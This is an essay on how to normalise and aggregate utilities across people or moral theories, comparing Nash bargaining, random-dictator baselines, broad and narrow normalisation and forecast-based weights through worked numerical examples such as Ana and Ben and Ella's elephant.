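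### Dividing the budget before bargaining

Kaczmarek and colleagues want to preserve the intuition that James should divide his money. Their "Moral Marketplace Theory" develops an approach that Plant explored in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). Each moral theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and an imaginary representative of the theory owns that share and can spend or trade it. The fallback is the outcome if the representatives all spend their shares separately. If they can do better together, they adopt the agreement that maximises Nash's product.

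For a donor torn between deworming pills and local soup kitchens, there is nothing to trade, so the money is divided according to the donor's credences. But separate spending can be wasteful. In another case, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Half of her money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the effects would cancel out.

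Kaczmarek and colleagues give each of two theories a score of 10 if all the money goes to its favourite charity, −10 if it all goes to the opposing one, and 3 if it all goes to malaria nets. The random-dictator fallback is worth 0 to both theories, and the Nash solution is to give everything to malaria nets.

An agent may value a share of the resources differently from an equal chance of controlling all of them. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 loaves, and Ana's utility is the square root of the number she gets. An even share is worth 7.07 to her, but an even chance of all 100 is worth only 5. Ben values both at 50. If they bargain from even shares, neither can gain without the other losing, so Ana keeps 50 loaves. If they bargain from the random dictator instead, she gets about 37. Maximising the normalised sum gives her 25.

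Some choices can't be divided, so Kaczmarek and colleagues replace each theory's share with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in that theory. This makes the fallback the random dictator. They illustrate this with 10 giraffes trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You can fully protect either shaft, or leave both alone, in which case some of the animals in each survive. Peter Singer's utilitarianism counts the animals equally, while Shelly Kagan's view, in this example, values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe.

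| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts alone | 16 | 8 |

With equal credence in the two views, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts alone is worth 16 and 8, gains of 1 and 0.5 over the lottery, and no mixture of options gives a higher product of gains. On each view, leaving both shafts alone is worse than that view's best option (worth 20 on Singer's and 10 on Kagan's) but much better than the other view's best option.

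When there is no such compromise, the lottery decides. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, which uses the lottery for bargaining but then selects the option with the highest probability, so the man would not be pushed.

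Removing the randomness can also leave a party with less than its fallback. If agreements can include lotteries, Ana and Ben would agree on a 77% chance of C and a 23% chance of A. The second version would then choose C, which gives Ana 4, although her fallback was worth 5. In a dispute with only two options, the second version always follows the more probable theory, so the other theory gains nothing from its chance of being the dictator.

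Kaczmarek and colleagues also use the ordinary product, without credences as exponents, and call the difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version unimportant for their purposes. The difference matters if we split a theory in two. If Ana's scores belong to one theory with a credence of 0.5, bargaining from the random dictator gives that theory 5.36. If they belong to two identical theories with credences of 0.25 each, the fallback is unchanged, but Ana's gain enters the product twice and each theory gets 5.48. Using the credences as exponents would prevent this change.

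Their reason for the fallback is that each theory is entitled to a fair share of the resources or of the chance to decide. This is a moral claim about how to treat theories, and it doesn't identify a division or lottery that would occur if bargaining failed.

### What people choose as the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the options that maximise the sum of utilities or those that maximise Nash's product. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" from three proposals by a local health department. Each proposal would help three groups of equal size, for example by reducing waiting times or the cost of a medical visit.

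In one scenario, the second proposal saves the three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, while the third saves each group 51 dollars. The second has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the third has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. The remaining proposal is no better than the third for any group and worse for two.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which the largest area marked the proposal with the highest sum, a chart in which the largest volume marked the one with the highest product, or both charts. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 responses to scenarios in which different proposals had the highest sum and the highest product.

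Participants chose the product's proposal in 116 of the 216 responses when they saw no chart, and in 145 to 165 when they saw at least one. They chose the sum's proposal in only 24 to 38. Random guessing would have produced about 72 for each. Participants still preferred the product when Moore and colleagues compared it with a sum that penalised inequality, at every penalty strength where the two rules led to different proposals.

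The responses without charts are weaker evidence. When the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, compared with at least 85 with charts. The question may also have favoured the product, because people could easily take "compromise" to mean an option that is reasonably good for everyone.

The study doesn't show which baseline people prefer. The outcomes were already in common units, such as dollars or days, so participants never had to decide how to compare one group's utility with another's. Moore and colleagues also used the same fallback for every group. They restricted all improvements to at least 1, because the product behaves badly below that, and treated 1 as the disagreement point throughout.

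A different fallback could reverse the result of maximising the product. In the scenario above, two groups would choose the second proposal if made dictator. The first group is indifferent between its two best proposals. If it picks the third proposal, the random dictator gives the second a two-thirds chance and the third, the even split that originally maximised the product, only a one-third chance. No alternative makes one group better off without hurting another, so Nash bargaining from this fallback keeps the lottery.

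## When information or the scope of the decision changes

The baselines so far come from a fixed list of options whose values everyone knows. But agents learn things between decisions, and one decision leads to another. An agent's gap is a difference between two expected utilities, so it can change whenever the agents revise their beliefs about what is possible or how likely it is.

Learning that an option is impossible can change the result even if that option would have lost anyway. Under range normalisation, learning that D is impossible has the same effect as deleting it, so C replaces B as the winner. Learning this about D doesn't affect the result under random-dictator normalisation, but learning it about B does. If Ana and Ben learn that B is impossible, Ben's favourite becomes C, so Ana's gap falls from 5 to 3 and Ben's from 5 to 3.5. C used to win outright but now ties with A.

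### The size of the universe

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined two people who don't know how much computation the universe can support. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support about 10^120 operations, which was Dai's best estimate for our universe, or an incomparably larger number.

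Tom and Eve can both gain from a bet. If the universe turns out to be small, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it turns out to be large, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Eve expects to make $450,000. Tom accepts because he thinks extra money could do much more good in the large universe.

Dai was worried about a single person torn between views like these. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which delegates for each moral theory bargain and vote. Dai realised that delegates who care about vast futures would have traded their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. Since our universe now looks small, delegates who care little about the far future would control his own parliament.

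In a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Dai pointed out that random-dictator normalisation has the same problem. Suppose someone has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a rival theory, and each theory has a different favourite option. A theory's stakes are the difference between the two favourites on that theory's scale. There is a 1% chance that the universe is large. Total utilitarianism's stakes are 1,000,000 if the universe is large and 1 if it is small, while the rival's stakes are always 1.

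Total utilitarianism's expected stakes are 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 10,000. With two equally probable theories, each theory's gap is half its expected stakes, so the rule divides total utilitarianism's scores by about 10,000 relative to the rival's. Total utilitarianism's stakes then count about 100 times as much as the rival's if the universe turns out to be large, and one ten-thousandth as much if it turns out to be small. The two theories have equal stakes on average, but their stakes are far from equal in either universe, and the person will find out which one they are in.

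### Normalising separately for each possibility

Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each value of the unknown quantity. If x is the size of the universe, then

weight given x = 1 / (expected utility under the agent's best policy, given x − expected utility under the random dictator, given x).

This divides total utilitarianism's stakes by 1,000,000 in the large universe and by 1 in the small one, so its stakes match the rival theory's in both. Learning the size of the universe no longer gives either theory more influence.

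However, the repair also rules out trades like Tom and Eve's. Suppose each universe offers a compromise that, on each theory's scale, is 60% of the way from the other theory's favourite to its own. With separate normalisation, the compromise scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 in each universe and either favourite scores 1, so the person chooses the compromise whatever the universe's size. Each theory then gets 60% of its stakes in expectation. Normalising once, before learning the size, would instead lead the person to follow total utilitarianism in a large universe and the rival in a small one, which gives total utilitarianism 99.99% of its stakes in expectation and the rival 99%.

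Dai had made the general point, when discussing the parliament, that without trades a person can end up choosing an option even though every theory they take seriously ranks some other option at least as high.

The repair can go wrong even when there is nobody to trade with. Suppose the person is certain of total utilitarianism and must choose between two projects before learning the size of the universe. The first would secure an extra 1% of the stakes if the universe is large, and the second an extra 50% if it is small. The first is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 in expectation, and the second about 0.5. If we keep the separate divisors of 1,000,000 and 1, the first project scores 0.0001 and the second still scores about 0.5. The person would therefore choose the second project, although the first is 200 times better under the only theory they believe.

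Armstrong noticed that this happens because dividing by a different number in each state changes the theory's expected utilities. He asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think more about it.

### Narrow and broad normalisation

We can also choose whether to normalise separately for each decision. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls methods that do so, such as Lockhart's, "narrow", and those that set the weights once for all the decisions a person might face "broad". The paper's preferred broad method equalises the expected range, variance or other measure of spread across possible sets of options. The probabilities of those sets come from the person's fundamental prior, which doesn't change as they learn.

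Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer broad methods partly because every narrow statistical method can produce a cycle. Their proof uses three theories and three options.

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two options are available, each theory's scores contain only one difference, and a narrow method makes that difference the same size for every theory. The original size of the difference then has no effect, and the method picks the option ranked higher by theories with more total credence.

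Between X and Y, theories R and T rank Y higher, so Y wins with a combined credence of 0.7. Between Y and Z, R and S rank Z higher, so Z wins with 0.7. Between Z and X, S and T rank X higher, so X wins with 0.6. The person chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, although neither their credences nor the theories have changed. Someone who started with X might pay a little to swap it for Y, then pay again for Z and again for X, ending up with X again but less money.

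The proof covers statistical methods, but random-dictator normalisation has the same problem if we recompute it for each decision. Between X and Y, the random dictator picks Y 70% of the time. The theories that prefer Y therefore have smaller gaps, which gives them even more weight, and Y still wins. The same happens in the other two decisions, so the cycle remains.

A broad method avoids the cycle by setting the weights from all three options together. Any of the statistical rules then weights the theories equally, because each theory has scores of 0, 1 and 2. The expected scores are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, so Z beats Y, and both beat X. Z beats X because R prefers Z by two points, while S and T each prefer X by only one.

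The authors consider the cycle a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. They give more weight to the fact that some decisions matter more under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, and a narrow method can't represent this difference.

Broad methods are much harder to use. To choose between two charities, a person would need to know roughly where both stand among all the options the person could ever have faced. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that they are trying to say which choices are correct, not which rules people should try to follow in practice. The distinction is reasonable, but a council that has to add up its residents' preferences by a deadline would still need a narrow method or a rough guess.

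### One decision or two

Bargaining also depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral theory. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory is strongly against killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

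| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, they disagree on both and have no compromise option. Nash's solution is then a fair coin toss for each decision. The two tosses make the four combinations equally likely, so each theory has an expected score of 0.

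If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each can concede the question it cares less about. Jenny then lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 on both theories. With a fallback of −10 for each theory, the product of their gains over the fallback is 19 × 19 = 361 for this combination and 0 for each theory's favourite.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the first approach a "small-world" model and the second a "grand-world" model. The grandest model would treat everything Jenny might ever decide as a single choice, which is far too complicated to use. They therefore want a theory to give the same answer across many different smaller models, which Nash bargaining does not do.

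They say that adding up the theories' scores avoids the problem as long as the theories treat the two questions as separate. But this requires keeping the same weights for both decisions. With equal weights and the scores in the table, letting the two die and reducing extinction risk each win by 19 to 1, whether or not Jenny considers the decisions together. If she normalises narrowly, each decision on its own is a tie, and she may as well toss the same two coins.

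Kaczmarek and colleagues agree that when someone faces a series of choices, each choice should give priority to the theory that sees higher stakes in it. A parliament that decides one action at a time can't arrange this. A commenter on Dai's post thought it would probably be better for the delegates to settle everything at once, but noted that this makes the model even harder to apply. This approach also leaves open what to do if the person later changes their mind about ethics. To cover that, the delegates would have to negotiate over every way the person's credences might change, weighted by probability.

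### Whose powers set the maximum

Even with a single decision, the best attainable outcome depends on who is pursuing it. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong combined several ethical views by applying range normalisation to policies. Dai asked whether the best policy meant the best a realistic human could do or the best an unlimited optimiser could do.

Removing realistic limits on an agent's power can greatly change a theory's relative weight. With unlimited power, a total utilitarian would take over the universe and fill it with pleasure. A realistic human might control one eight-billionth of it, so removing the limits makes the gap 8 billion times larger. On a theory with strongly diminishing returns, controlling everything might be only twice as good as controlling a small share, or 100 times as good. Switching from the realistic standard to the unlimited one would therefore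 divide total utilitarianism's weight relative to that theory by 4 billion in the first case and by 80 million in the second.

Armstrong first replied that either standard would work, then said that he meant the best and worst that the person could do. Dai found this strange, especially if an AI is going to act on the result, because the AI would infer different values for two people who differed only in capability. Armstrong answered that the gap is supposed to include the full effect of a person switching from opposing a utility function to maximising it. That effect is huge if the person is about to program an AI.

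This explains what the gap measures, but not why somebody's abilities should determine how much one of their values counts against another. Ana and Ben don't have this difficulty because they are choosing from a list, and either could choose anything on it as dictator. Nobody has such a list for a whole life, and the random dictator's favourite policies depend on how much power we imagine the dictator to have.

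### Fixing the weights or recomputing them

For someone who hasn't yet learned the size of the universe, the earlier example gives three possible rules.

| Rule | Plan before learning the size | Choice after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weights in advance | Total utilitarianism if large, rival if small | The same |
| Recompute the weights after learning | Total utilitarianism if large, rival if small | The compromise |
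| Normalise separately for each size | The compromise | The compromise |

The second rule makes the person abandon their own plan no matter what they learn. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord raise a similar objection to measuring spread with a person's current probabilities instead of their fundamental prior. The person might have to choose an option knowing that, once they had, they would wish they had chosen another. Normalising separately for each size keeps the person consistent, but it requires giving up a plan that both theories prefer.

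Recomputing the normalisation can also magnify trivial stakes. In another of Armstrong's examples, one utility function will be settled as 0 or 1 within a day, and after that it can change by at most one part in 10 billion. A second function is 1 if a person does the same thing every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. Today the two have equal ranges. If the person keeps to the routine and normalises again in two days, the tiny changes still possible in the first function will count for as much as the whole ten-year project.

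Armstrong therefore said we should normalise only once. Dai objected that we would almost certainly regret this, which suggested to him that something was wrong with the idea. He preferred to keep our options open and treat normalisation as a second-best method for when time or competition forces a choice. Armstrong thought any method based on expected future differences would inevitably have this problem. We could imagine normalising at some idealised moment in the past, before we knew anything about our situation, but we would still have to pick the moment.

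Broad normalisation sets that moment by using the fundamental prior. It avoids cycles and makes beneficial trades possible, but it doesn't solve Dai's original problem. If the prior gives large universes a 1% chance, as in the example, then in a small universe total utilitarianism still counts for one ten-thousandth as much as its rival.

Tom would have to accept a similar loss, because he agreed to the bet and could have won. It is less clear why a bet that was never made should bind someone's moral theories. Dai argued that if a total utilitarian should have made such a deal, it would be rational to act as if they had. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he granted that a total utilitarian might not accept this.

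## Optimiser-based baselines and unrealised desires, 2025

The fundamental prior leaves out everything a person has learned about the world. In August 2025 a preference utilitarian (someone who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible in total) made nearly the opposite suggestion on an internet forum. An institution or a superintelligence that adds up people's utilities also has beliefs about what will happen, including what it will do itself. These beliefs give each person an expected utility, and the suggestion was to divide each person's utilities by it:

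weight = 1 / (expected utility under the optimiser's forecast).

Everyone's expected utility is then 1. This rule is attractive because it ignores outcomes that won't happen. The forecast gives D a probability of zero, so it makes no difference whether Ana values D at −30 or −3,000. How much someone wants an option they won't get doesn't matter either.

### The elephant

In the forum writer's example, everyone wants food, with diminishing returns, and one person also wants a pet elephant. Providing the elephant would use up a lot of food, so the optimiser doesn't provide it. But if the normalisation gives everyone the same total amount of caring, the person who wanted the elephant counts as caring less about food, and so gets less of it than everyone else.

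Suppose Ella and Finn have 100 units of food to divide, and each gets utility equal to the square root of their share. Ella also values an elephant at 12, but buying it would use up all the food. She would prefer the elephant even to having all 100 units herself, which would be worth 10 to her.

Ella's utilities run from 0 to 12 and Finn's from 0 to 10, so range normalisation divides hers by 12 and his by 10. Buying the elephant then scores 1 and the best division of the food scores 1.30, so the elephant is not bought. However, Ella's larger divisor makes her food count for less than Finn's, and the best division gives her 41 units and him 59. If she had never wanted an elephant, they would have got 50 each.

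Random-dictator normalisation does the same. As dictator, Ella would buy the elephant and Finn would take all the food, so under a random dictator her expected utility is 6 and his is 5. The gaps are also 6 and 5, in the same ratio as the ranges, so Ella again gets 41 units.

The more she wants the elephant, the less food she gets. She gets 20 units of food if the elephant is worth 20 to her, and about one if it is worth 100. She never gets the elephant either, because buying it always scores exactly 1 and some division of the food always scores more.

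Restricting attention to the Pareto frontier dealt with D, but it doesn't help here. The elephant is on the frontier, since nothing else gives Ella as much utility. We also can't leave out her wish as impossible to fulfil, because the elephant can be bought. We could have done so if she had wanted the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars.

Ella does care less about food compared with everything else she wants, as someone who accepts range normalisation might point out, but it doesn't follow that she cares less about food than Finn does. The two would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles over food. Their preferences alone can't establish that a meal matters equally to both, but they give no reason to think it matters less to her.

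Weights based on the optimiser's forecast avoid the problem. If it forecasts that Ella and Finn will get 50 units each, both have an expected utility of 7.07. Their weights are therefore equal, and the best choice is 50 units each, as forecast.

### Why every plan can score the same

The forum writer then noticed that this solution was incomplete. In a deterministic world, an optimiser that predicts its own actions forecasts a single outcome. Rescaling sets everyone's utility for that outcome to 1, whatever it is. The optimiser could therefore take any action and still maximise the total.

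For Ella and Finn, dividing the food evenly scores 7.07/7.07 + 7.07/7.07 = 2. Giving Ella one unit and Finn 99 scores 1/1 + 9.95/9.95, which is also 2. Giving them one unit each and throwing the other 98 away scores 2 as well.

Uncertainty about the world wouldn't prevent this. If half of the food might spoil, each plan would still give Ella some expected utility, and dividing that utility by itself would still give 1. The scores are all the same because each plan's score is scaled by that plan's own expected utility.

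Dividing each agent's utility by its spread under the forecast, as variance normalisation would, doesn't help. If the forecast is certain, nobody's utility varies, so every weight is infinite.

### The arbitrary zero

Dividing by expected utility also makes the decision depend on where each person's zero is, because moving a zero changes the weights. The forum writer thought there was no need to fix the zeros, which is correct only once the weights are set.

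Suppose the forecast is that Ana and Ben will get C. Their expected utilities are 4 and 7, so we divide Ana's utilities by 4 and Ben's by 7. A then scores 2.5, C scores 2 and B scores 1.43, so A wins. If we first add 10 to all of Ana's utilities, her expected utility is 14. Now B scores 2.14, C scores 2 and A scores 1.43, so B wins, although Ana's preferences have not changed.

Subtracting a constant can be worse. If we subtract 4 from all of Ana's original utilities, her expected utility is 0 and she has no finite weight. If we subtract 5, her weight is negative, so any gain for her lowers the sum.

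The earlier normalisations didn't have this problem because they divided by a difference between two utilities, and a constant cancels out of a difference. We can do the same here by choosing a fixed reference level d for each person and measuring gains from it:

weight = 1 / (expected utility under the forecast − d).

The forecast replaces the agent's favourite option in the usual formula for a baseline rule, and d is the baseline. For Ella and Finn, it seems natural to set d to the utility of having no food and no elephant, which is 0 for both. For Ana and Ben, with the original numbers, d is each one's utility for the other's favourite.

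### Requiring the forecast to come true

In the example where A won, the optimiser forecast C and then chose A, so its forecast was wrong. Forecasting A would also have been wrong. Ben gains nothing from A, so his weight would be infinite and the optimiser would choose B. Forecasting B would give Ana an infinite weight, and the optimiser would choose A.

We can therefore require that a plan still has the highest score under the weights it generates. Every plan would get the same score if each were scored with its own weights, so this test scores all the plans with the weights of the plan being tested. The table shows the results for three forecasts for Ana and Ben, with d set to 0 for both.

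| Forecast | Gains for Ana and Ben | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 and 7 | 2.50 | 1.43 | 2.00 | A |
| Even chance of A and B | 5 and 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.20 | C |
| 83% C, 17% A | 5 and 5.83 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 2.00 | A and C tie |

Only the last forecast can come true. A and C each score 2, while D scores −6. Every lottery between A and C therefore also scores 2, including the one in the forecast.

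This is also the lottery that maximised Nash's product from a fallback of 0. The same thing happens in general. Suppose a plan x gives each of n agents a positive gain over d. Under the weights that x generates, x scores n and any other plan y scores

(first agent's gain under y / first agent's gain under x) + … + (last agent's gain under y / last agent's gain under x).

If x passes the test, this sum is at most n, so the ratios average at most 1. Non-negative numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1. So if y leaves nobody below d, the product of the gains under y can't exceed the product under x. Any plan that passes the test is therefore a Nash solution.

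The converse relies on lotteries. Suppose x fails the test because the ratios for some plan y add up to more than n. We can then move a small probability ε from x to y. This multiplies each agent's gain by 1 + ε(ratio − 1), and so multiplies the product of the gains by about 1 + ε(sum of the ratios − n). That is more than 1, so x doesn't maximise the product.

The test was already well known as "proportional fairness". *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) traces it to work on communication networks in the 1990s and notes that multiplying an agent's utilities by a constant doesn't affect it. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) calls the test's equivalence to the Nash solution a folklore result. Equivalently, a plan passes the test if no switch to another plan produces percentage gains that add up to more than the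 percentage losses.

Without lotteries, there may be no plan that passes. C has the highest product of the four options, but it loses to A under its own weights. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) prove in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* that a proportionally fair solution always maximises the product and is unique (counting solutions with the same utilities as one). They also prove that a problem with indivisible items may have no proportionally fair solution.

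### What happens to the elephant

For Ella and Finn, the plan that passes the test is 50 units of food each. According to *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023), the Nash solution to problems of this kind is where the utility of a little more food, divided by the utility of the food a person has, is the same for both people. When utility is the square root of the amount, this ratio is 1 divided by twice the amount, so the amounts must be equal.

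Under the weights for this plan, the even division scores 2 and the elephant scores 12/7.07 = 1.70. Unless the elephant is worth more than 14.14 to Ella, her wish for it doesn't change the outcome or reduce the food she gets. This follows from Nash's independence axiom, which applies because d stays fixed.

If the elephant is worth 20 to Ella, it does affect the plan, which becomes a lottery with a one-in-three chance of buying the elephant. Otherwise, Ella gets 25 units of food and Finn gets 75. Ella gives up some food for the chance of an elephant, and Finn's expected utility falls from 7.07 to 5.77. The method therefore protects people from losing out because of their own unrealised desires, but they can still lose out when the plan starts to satisfy someone else's stronger desires.

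### Shapley's weights

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had arrived at essentially the same condition in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967). In his account, an outcome is acceptable only if the agents' utilities can be rescaled so that it is both efficient (it has the highest total utility) and equitable (it divides the gains equally).

Everyone's rescaled gain is equal only if each person's weight is the reciprocal of their gain, times a common factor. The optimiser gets these weights from its forecast. The outcome is efficient under them if no other plan has a higher weighted total, which is equivalent to the forecast coming true.

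In the example of Ana and Ben, C is efficient when Ben's relative weight is between 6/7 and 4/3. But Ana's gain of 4 and Ben's gain of 7 count as equal only if his relative weight is 4/7. No weight meets both conditions, so C isn't acceptable. A lottery with an 83% chance of C and a 17% chance of A meets both at a weight of 6/7.

Matveenko's *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights* reports that Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, edgeworth, shapley, nash*, interpreted these two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian. On that reading, the Nash solution is the outcome that a utilitarian and an egalitarian can agree on if they can choose the exchange rate together.

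That freedom weakens the argument somewhat. C is utilitarian at one exchange rate and egalitarian at another, and it fails only because the two rates differ. This is a good reason to reject C if we want one rate to serve both purposes. But the rate of 6/7 doesn't measure how strongly Ana and Ben feel, and a utilitarian who already counted their utilities equally would still prefer C. Shapley described comparison between people as a "nonbasic, derivative concept" in the published version of his paper, reprinted as *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988). The comparison comes from the solution, so we can't use it as independent evidence that the solution is fair.

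It also matters that the rescaled gains are equal. A weaker egalitarian might only want to maximise the smallest rescaled gain. Suppose Cara can gain at most 1 and her best outcome doesn't interfere with anything Ana and Ben might do. If we give her a tiny weight, her rescaled gain is always the smallest. Any plan that gives her 1 then satisfies the weaker egalitarian, however it treats Ana and Ben, and many different plans can satisfy the utilitarian as well.

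### Finding the weights by trial and error

An optimiser that starts with any forecast, works out what it would choose, and uses that choice as the next forecast may never reach a correct one. If the forecast gives Ella 41 units and Finn 59, her smaller utility gives her a larger weight, so the best plan gives her 59 and him 41. Using that plan as the forecast leads back to 41 for Ella and 59 for Finn, and the cycle never ends. For Ana and Ben, starting from C leads to A, then B, then A again.

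Matveenko studied a similar process that goes the other way. It starts with weights and finds the outcome on the Pareto frontier at which the weighted gains are equal. Then it finds the weights that would make this outcome efficient, and repeats. If the weights start equal, Ana and Ben first get 5.38 each, from a lottery with a 77% chance of C and a 23% chance of A. The weight that makes this lottery efficient is 6/7, and equalising their gains at that weight gives the 83% lottery, where the process stops.

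Whether this converges depends on the shape of the frontier. In Matveenko's example, the frontier consists of the points where a weighted sum of the two utilities, each raised to a power p, is constant. The process converges if p is less than 2 and it starts close enough to the solution. Square-root utilities for food give a p of exactly 2, so Ella and Finn would alternate under this process too. Revising the forecast directly converges when p is greater than 2 instead, for example if utility is the cube root of the amount of food.

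An optimiser can maximise the product directly, so none of this is a problem for the solution itself. But it does mean that an optimiser can't rely on repeated updating to make its forecasts correct.

### Measuring the shortfall instead

Another way to base weights on the optimiser's choice is the suggestion, from a commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, to make that choice the next baseline and look for a fixed point. The weights would then be

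weight = 1 / (utility of the agent's favourite option − expected utility under the chosen plan).

This rule needs no zero point, because adding a constant to an agent's utility doesn't change the difference. Unlike the previous rule, it measures how far each agent falls short of their favourite, so agents who do well under the forecast get more weight instead of less.

With random-dictator weights, Ana and Ben get C. Ana then falls short of her favourite by 6 and Ben by 3, so Ben's utility gets twice the weight of Ana's. B now scores 20, C scores 18 and A scores 10, so the choice moves to B. Ben's shortfall is then 0 and his relative weight is infinite, so repeating the process never changes the choice again.

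A would have been just as stable. Any plan that gives one agent their favourite option, while everyone else falls short of theirs, gives that agent absolute priority, so every dictatorship is stable. Infinite weights arise much more easily here than under random-dictator normalisation, because an agent only has to be getting their favourite option already.

One compromise also confirms itself, a lottery with a 71% chance of C and a 29% chance of A, which gives Ana 5.71 and Ben 5. But it isn't stable, because a slightly higher chance of C makes the next choice C and the one after that B, while a slightly lower chance makes the next choice A. So whether Ana or Ben ends up as dictator depends on where the process starts.

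Cookson and colleagues found the same pattern when they adapted proportional fairness to burdens. If two people must divide a chore that would be a burden of 1 to either of them, an even split passes the test, but so does giving the whole chore to either person. They focus particularly on solutions in which everyone bears some burden. That condition would rule out the dictatorships for Ana and Ben and leave the 71% lottery, but an optimiser that rescales repeatedly would still move away from the lottery.

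Rescaling this way also makes double counting worse, as the commenter expected. If two opposed theories have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, one more rescaling makes the first theory's 81-to-1 advantage infinite. If we instead measure gains from the worse option and multiply each weight by the theory's credence, the only consistent plan is the one Nash bargaining selected, which gives the first theory's favourite a 90% chance.

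Measuring shortfalls also brings back the penalty for wanting an elephant. Suppose Ella and Finn start with 50 units of food each. Ella's utility is 7.07 but could have been 12, so her shortfall is 4.93, while Finn's is 2.93. The next plan gives her only 26 units of food. This increases her shortfall and reduces his, so the plan after that gives her 4 units, and the next one 0.04.

### Is the random dictator a better baseline?

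After reading Armstrong's post, the forum writer concluded that normalising by the random dictator would "definitely work better" than normalising by outcomes the optimiser determines, although the random dictator was never anyone's BATNA. Whether it would work better depends on the optimiser-based rule.

The random dictator is a better baseline than one that measures shortfalls. Ella loses 9 units of food under the random dictator, but she loses almost everything when her shortfall is repeatedly rescaled. The random dictator is also better than the original proposal, which gives every plan the same score. It avoids that problem because its lottery doesn't depend on which plan we are evaluating.

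But it is wrong about elephants if the optimiser measures gains from a fixed zero and has to forecast its own choice correctly. Ella then gets 50 units instead of 41. The random dictator's remaining advantage is that it doesn't need a zero, and the choice of zero can matter a great deal.

The forum writer gave an example of this. Somebody wants there to be no elephants, and there are none, mainly because an elephant would take too much food. Should that person get less food because one of their wishes has already come true? Suppose Finn gains an extra 5 from a world without elephants. If d is each person's worst outcome, Finn's is having no food while Ella has an elephant. The absence of elephants then counts as a gain for him, so he gets only 35 units of food to Ella's 65. If d is instead a world with no food and no elephant, the extra 5 cancels out and they get 50 each.

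Another forum user thought the mistake was to aggregate everyone's preferences about the whole world at once, and proposed dividing the world into smaller projects, each with its own stakeholders. An elephant would be a matter for Ella's household, and she could have one if she had enough resources. Her 50 units of food aren't enough, so wanting an elephant wouldn't change her share or Finn's. The original writer replied that such boundaries would also allow someone to torture an elephant at home, no matter how much this upset everyone else.

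We could also use the random dictator as the zero. Ella's d is then 6 and Finn's is 5, because she might win the draw and buy the elephant. The Nash solution from that point gives her 56 units of food and him 44. Wanting an elephant therefore gets Ella 6 more units of food when the random dictator is the fallback, but 9 fewer when it sets the exchange rate.

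## The objection that the baseline was never a real alternative

The forum writer who preferred the random-dictator baseline to the optimiser's own forecast still thought it was flawed. In bargaining, a person's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what they can get by walking away. If Ana and Ben failed to agree, nobody would hold a lottery to make one of them dictator, so the lottery was never either person's BATNA. The writer concluded that a rule with this baseline optimises for a world that isn't real.

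This objection could mean that the rule picks impossible or wasteful outcomes, that imaginary outcomes affect how much each person gets, or that people with better alternatives will refuse what the rule picks.

### Real choices from an imaginary baseline

Random-dictator normalisation uses the lottery only to set the weights. The final choice comes from the options Ana and Ben actually have, so it is always possible.

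The rule also always makes an efficient choice, as long as both weights are positive. If one option is better for Ana than another and no worse for Ben, it has a higher weighted sum, so the rule won't choose the other option. This is true wherever the weights come from, even if they are chosen at random.

A realistic baseline gives no extra protection against waste. The most realistic baseline was the optimiser's forecast, and dividing each person's utility by its expected value under that forecast gave sharing the food the same score as throwing nearly all of it away.

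But efficiency doesn't settle much. A, B and C are all efficient, and the weights determine which of them wins.

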